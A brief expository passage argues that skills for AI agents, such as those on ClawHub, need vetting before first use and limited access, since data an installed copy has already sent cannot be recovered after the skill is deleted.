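Search engines could index a page and demote it later because the harm done in the meantime was small. When ClawHub deletes a skill, new downloads stop, but nobody can retrieve the data that installed copies have already sent. Checks before the first call and limits on what a new tool can access therefore matter more for tools than they did for web pages. For example, an agent can reasonably use an untested tool to check the weather forecast, but it should not give that tool access to the user's mailbox.
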